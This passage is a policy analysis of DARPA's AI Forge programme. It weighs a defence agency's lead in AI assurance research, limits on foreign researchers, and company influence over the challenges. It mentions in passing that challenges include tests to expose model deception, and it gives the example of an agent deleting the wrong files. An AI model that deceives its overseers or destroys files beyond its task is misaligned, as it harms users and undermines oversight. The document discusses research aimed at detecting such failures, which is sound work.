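AI Forge's challenges emphasise machine learning and alignment, while DARPA funds work on logic and proof through these separate programmes. Because the programmes have different applicants, the two groups of researchers are less likely to combine their methods than they were under Assured Autonomy, which required them to work on the same vehicle.

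### Should a defence agency lead?

DARPA's case for leading begins with the claim that the market leaves a gap. In the talk *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026), the manager of AI Forge, argued that commercial developers optimise for speed and usefulness, that national security needs "verifiable trust under fire", and that "the market will not solve this organically". NSF grantees had made a similar argument about safety research in general. The claim is more plausible for tasks such as keeping an agent from mixing secret and unclassified data, which few commercial customers need, than for interpretability, which AI companies already study.

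A shortage of commercial research would justify public money from any agency, but the armed forces are also customers with a practical reason to want assurance. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), who include staff of the Pentagon's AI office, wrote that uncertainty about how to test and assure AI may hinder military adoption. Officials who have to certify a system can say what evidence would persuade them, and their agencies can supply realistic tasks. Companies can supply computing and access to their most capable models, which most universities cannot afford. Marge pointed out that some research is hard for either companies or universities to do alone, because companies have the scale and universities have the breadth.

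NSF joined for similar reasons. Erwin Gianchandani, who runs its directorate for technology and partnerships, said that linking companies and universities with the needs of the intelligence agencies would benefit national security and "ultimately, all Americans". NSF's earlier programme on safe learning systems had covered medicine, finance and criminal justice. None of AI Forge's 15 challenges is specifically about those uses.

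That difference is the main objection to a military lead. DARPA wants systems that follow the operator's intent, but a system can follow that intent perfectly and still harm people whom the operator ignored or misidentified. The NSF's grantees and ARIA had both asked how to take account of the people a machine affects. AI Forge has no such challenge. Its stated hypothesis is that research can speed up the adoption of AI, so researchers in the programme have little reason to ask whether some uses should go ahead.

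The objection is weaker for the tools themselves. A method that shows why an agent deleted the wrong files is as useful to a hospital as to an army, and DARPA wants the results released under open licences. HACMS also showed that a military agency can pay people to find faults in its own projects and publish what they found. Better evidence can give certifying officials grounds to refuse a system as well as to approve one.

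Restrictions on foreign researchers are a more definite drawback. Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Others may participate, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a separate justification and identity documents and be approved before Pitch Day. The Department of War also has its own guidance on security reviews for the fundamental research it funds. By contrast, applicants to the Alignment Project came from 42 countries. HACMS relied on a kernel from Australia, a compiler from France and attackers from Oxford, and none of those groups could lead a project in AI Forge.

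Screening makes sense where researchers will handle sensitive data or a company's unreleased models, but it makes less sense as protection for results that DARPA intends everyone to share. For such results, screening mainly affects who does the work, and a one-year project leaves little time to wait for approvals.

The companies' influence is harder to assess. They helped define the challenges and, according to Marge's slides, sit on a scientific advisory board. DARPA warned universities that it would share their responses with company representatives, and it tells companies on its programme page that taking part can help them "shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Companies that help decide how officials will verify AI have an interest in tests that their own products can pass.

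The governing council makes the final choice of projects, but DARPA does not specify in its published account how much weight the council gives to the companies' advice. The NSF's rules for its private partners on safe learning systems were clearer because they gave the NSF sole authority over awards.

The June challenges ask for some work that could embarrass the companies that make the models, such as records of where a model's data and code came from and tests that expose deception. But the challenge on long-running failures asks researchers to find the cause "without access to model internals". Researchers need such methods because many customers will never see inside the models they use. If the methods worked, though, companies would have less reason to give outsiders access.
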